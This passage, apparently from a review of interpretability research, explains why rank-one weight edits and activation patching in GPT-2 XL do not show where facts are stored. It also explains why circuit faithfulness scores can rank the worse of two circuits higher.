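The same question arises when researchers try to change a fact a model has learned. They might trace a fact to a layer by patching, then edit the weights there. A common method makes a rank-one edit to the matrix with which an MLP writes to the residual stream:

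$$W' = W + ab^\top$$

Here $b$ determines which activations trigger the change, and $a$ determines what the edit adds to the output. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase, Bansal and colleagues that rank-one edits can work even in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored. This suggests that a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. For each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that changed one answer into the other. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They also proved that for every such patch, there is a rank-one edit that gives the same MLP output at the patched token. In their tests, the edit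 and the patch had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions.

An edit can succeed by activating an unused pathway through a layer that doesn't store the fact. Each direction in the experiment was fitted to a single pair of facts, which makes such a pathway easier to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary edits work this way. The paper also cites studies in which changing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. A researcher who wants an edit to carry over to related facts can include those facts when comparing layers.

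### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Choosing by outcome also fails if the outcome measure ranks the candidates wrongly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested for this with circuits of equal size. They calculated the usual faithfulness score on 100 prompts by keeping a circuit's connections, replacing the signals on all the others, and checking how closely the output probabilities matched the full model's. On 100 different prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, except on one task, where they measured how often it gave the correct answer.

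They compared circuits from four automated discovery methods on four language-model tasks. The circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The score was therefore useful but often wrong. Some reversals are unsurprising, because a small change in probabilities can switch an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts may explain others.

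Larger failures are harder to explain this way. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues made small and large changes to circuits that earlier researchers had identified. On a year-comparison task, they calculated the score with outside signals set to zero, and it ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, the higher-ranked circuit was 25.5 points less accurate on average.

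They attribute part of the problem to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings, but they had selected these cases, so the figure doesn't show how common this cause is. Their test on new prompts also replaced signals from outside the circuits, using activations from other prompts, so it didn't test the circuits under normal conditions. They didn't test a score based on activations alone, which might rank the circuits no better.
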